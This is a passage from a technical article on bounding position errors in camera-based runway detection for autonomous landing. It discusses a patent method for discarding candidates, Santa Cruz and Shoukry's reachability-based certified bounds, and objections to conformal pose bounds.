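To avoid wrongly discarding a candidate, the method in the patent application removes one only when it is improbable enough relative to the allowed integrity failure rate. This calculation needs trustworthy error models for the altimeter and inertial sensors, but those are established instruments. The second probability still needs an overbound for ordinary feature errors, so the method removes only the gross errors that come from ambiguity.

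A network that reports one position per corner gives the system no alternatives to list. But the heat maps inside the network built by Valentin and colleagues could show two peaks if two edges are plausible, and keeping both would sometimes widen the final bound only slightly. If the candidates for the far end were the true edge and one 184 metres nearer, the heights computed in the earlier camera example would differ by only about 3 metres. If the true edge produces no peak, though, the correct match is missing and the final bound doesn't cover it.

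### Bounds from geometry alone

A runway is a simple shape of known size, and the laws of perspective determine exactly how it looks from any pose. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use this geometry to bound the position error without a probability distribution.

They divide the possible poses into small boxes. For each box, they calculate every pixel that the runway's two edge lines could occupy from any pose inside it. To do this, they write the perspective equations as a neural network with weights chosen by hand instead of learned, because methods already exist for bounding a network's outputs over a range of inputs.

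In flight, for each box, the system erases all pixels in the image that the runway couldn't occupy. It then checks whether the remaining lines have the position and angle of a runway seen from that box. The boxes that pass form the set of possible poses. A separate, trained network estimates the pose. The system uses this estimate if it lies inside the set, and the centre of the set otherwise. The error can't exceed the size of the set, however badly the trained network fails.

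Smaller boxes give a tighter bound, but the poses have four dimensions (three for position and one for pitch), so halving the width of the boxes multiplies their number by 16.

The guarantee is a mathematical proof that holds for images that satisfy its assumptions. Each pixel must be either black or white, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry achieve with an *event camera*, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The lens must be ideal, and the aircraft must not roll or turn sideways. The runway's edge lines must appear in the image exactly as the geometry predicts. Other objects may appear, but they must not touch the area around the runway lines or look like a runway.

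Some of these restrictions seem removable. A designer could correct for the lens and add the two missing angles, though this would require many more boxes. The assumptions about the scene are harder to remove, because worn paint, a shadow across the edge or an aircraft waiting beside the runway could violate them. To meet the satellite requirement, the designer would have to show that such scenes go undetected in fewer than one approach in five million, which is again a claim about rare images.

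Bruvik and colleagues make a related objection to certified and conformal pose bounds in general. These bounds don't list the faults they cover or divide a risk budget among those faults, so a designer can't compare the bounds directly with an alert limit. Conformal prediction also needs many calibration images when the allowed risk is small, about ten million for a finite margin that fails at most once in ten million images.

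Santa Cruz and Shoukry suggest that a pattern more intricate than two lines would be harder to confuse with other objects. Runway numbers, threshold stripes and lights could form such a pattern and make it easy to rule out a taxiway or a road, but a parallel runway may have nearly all the same markings.
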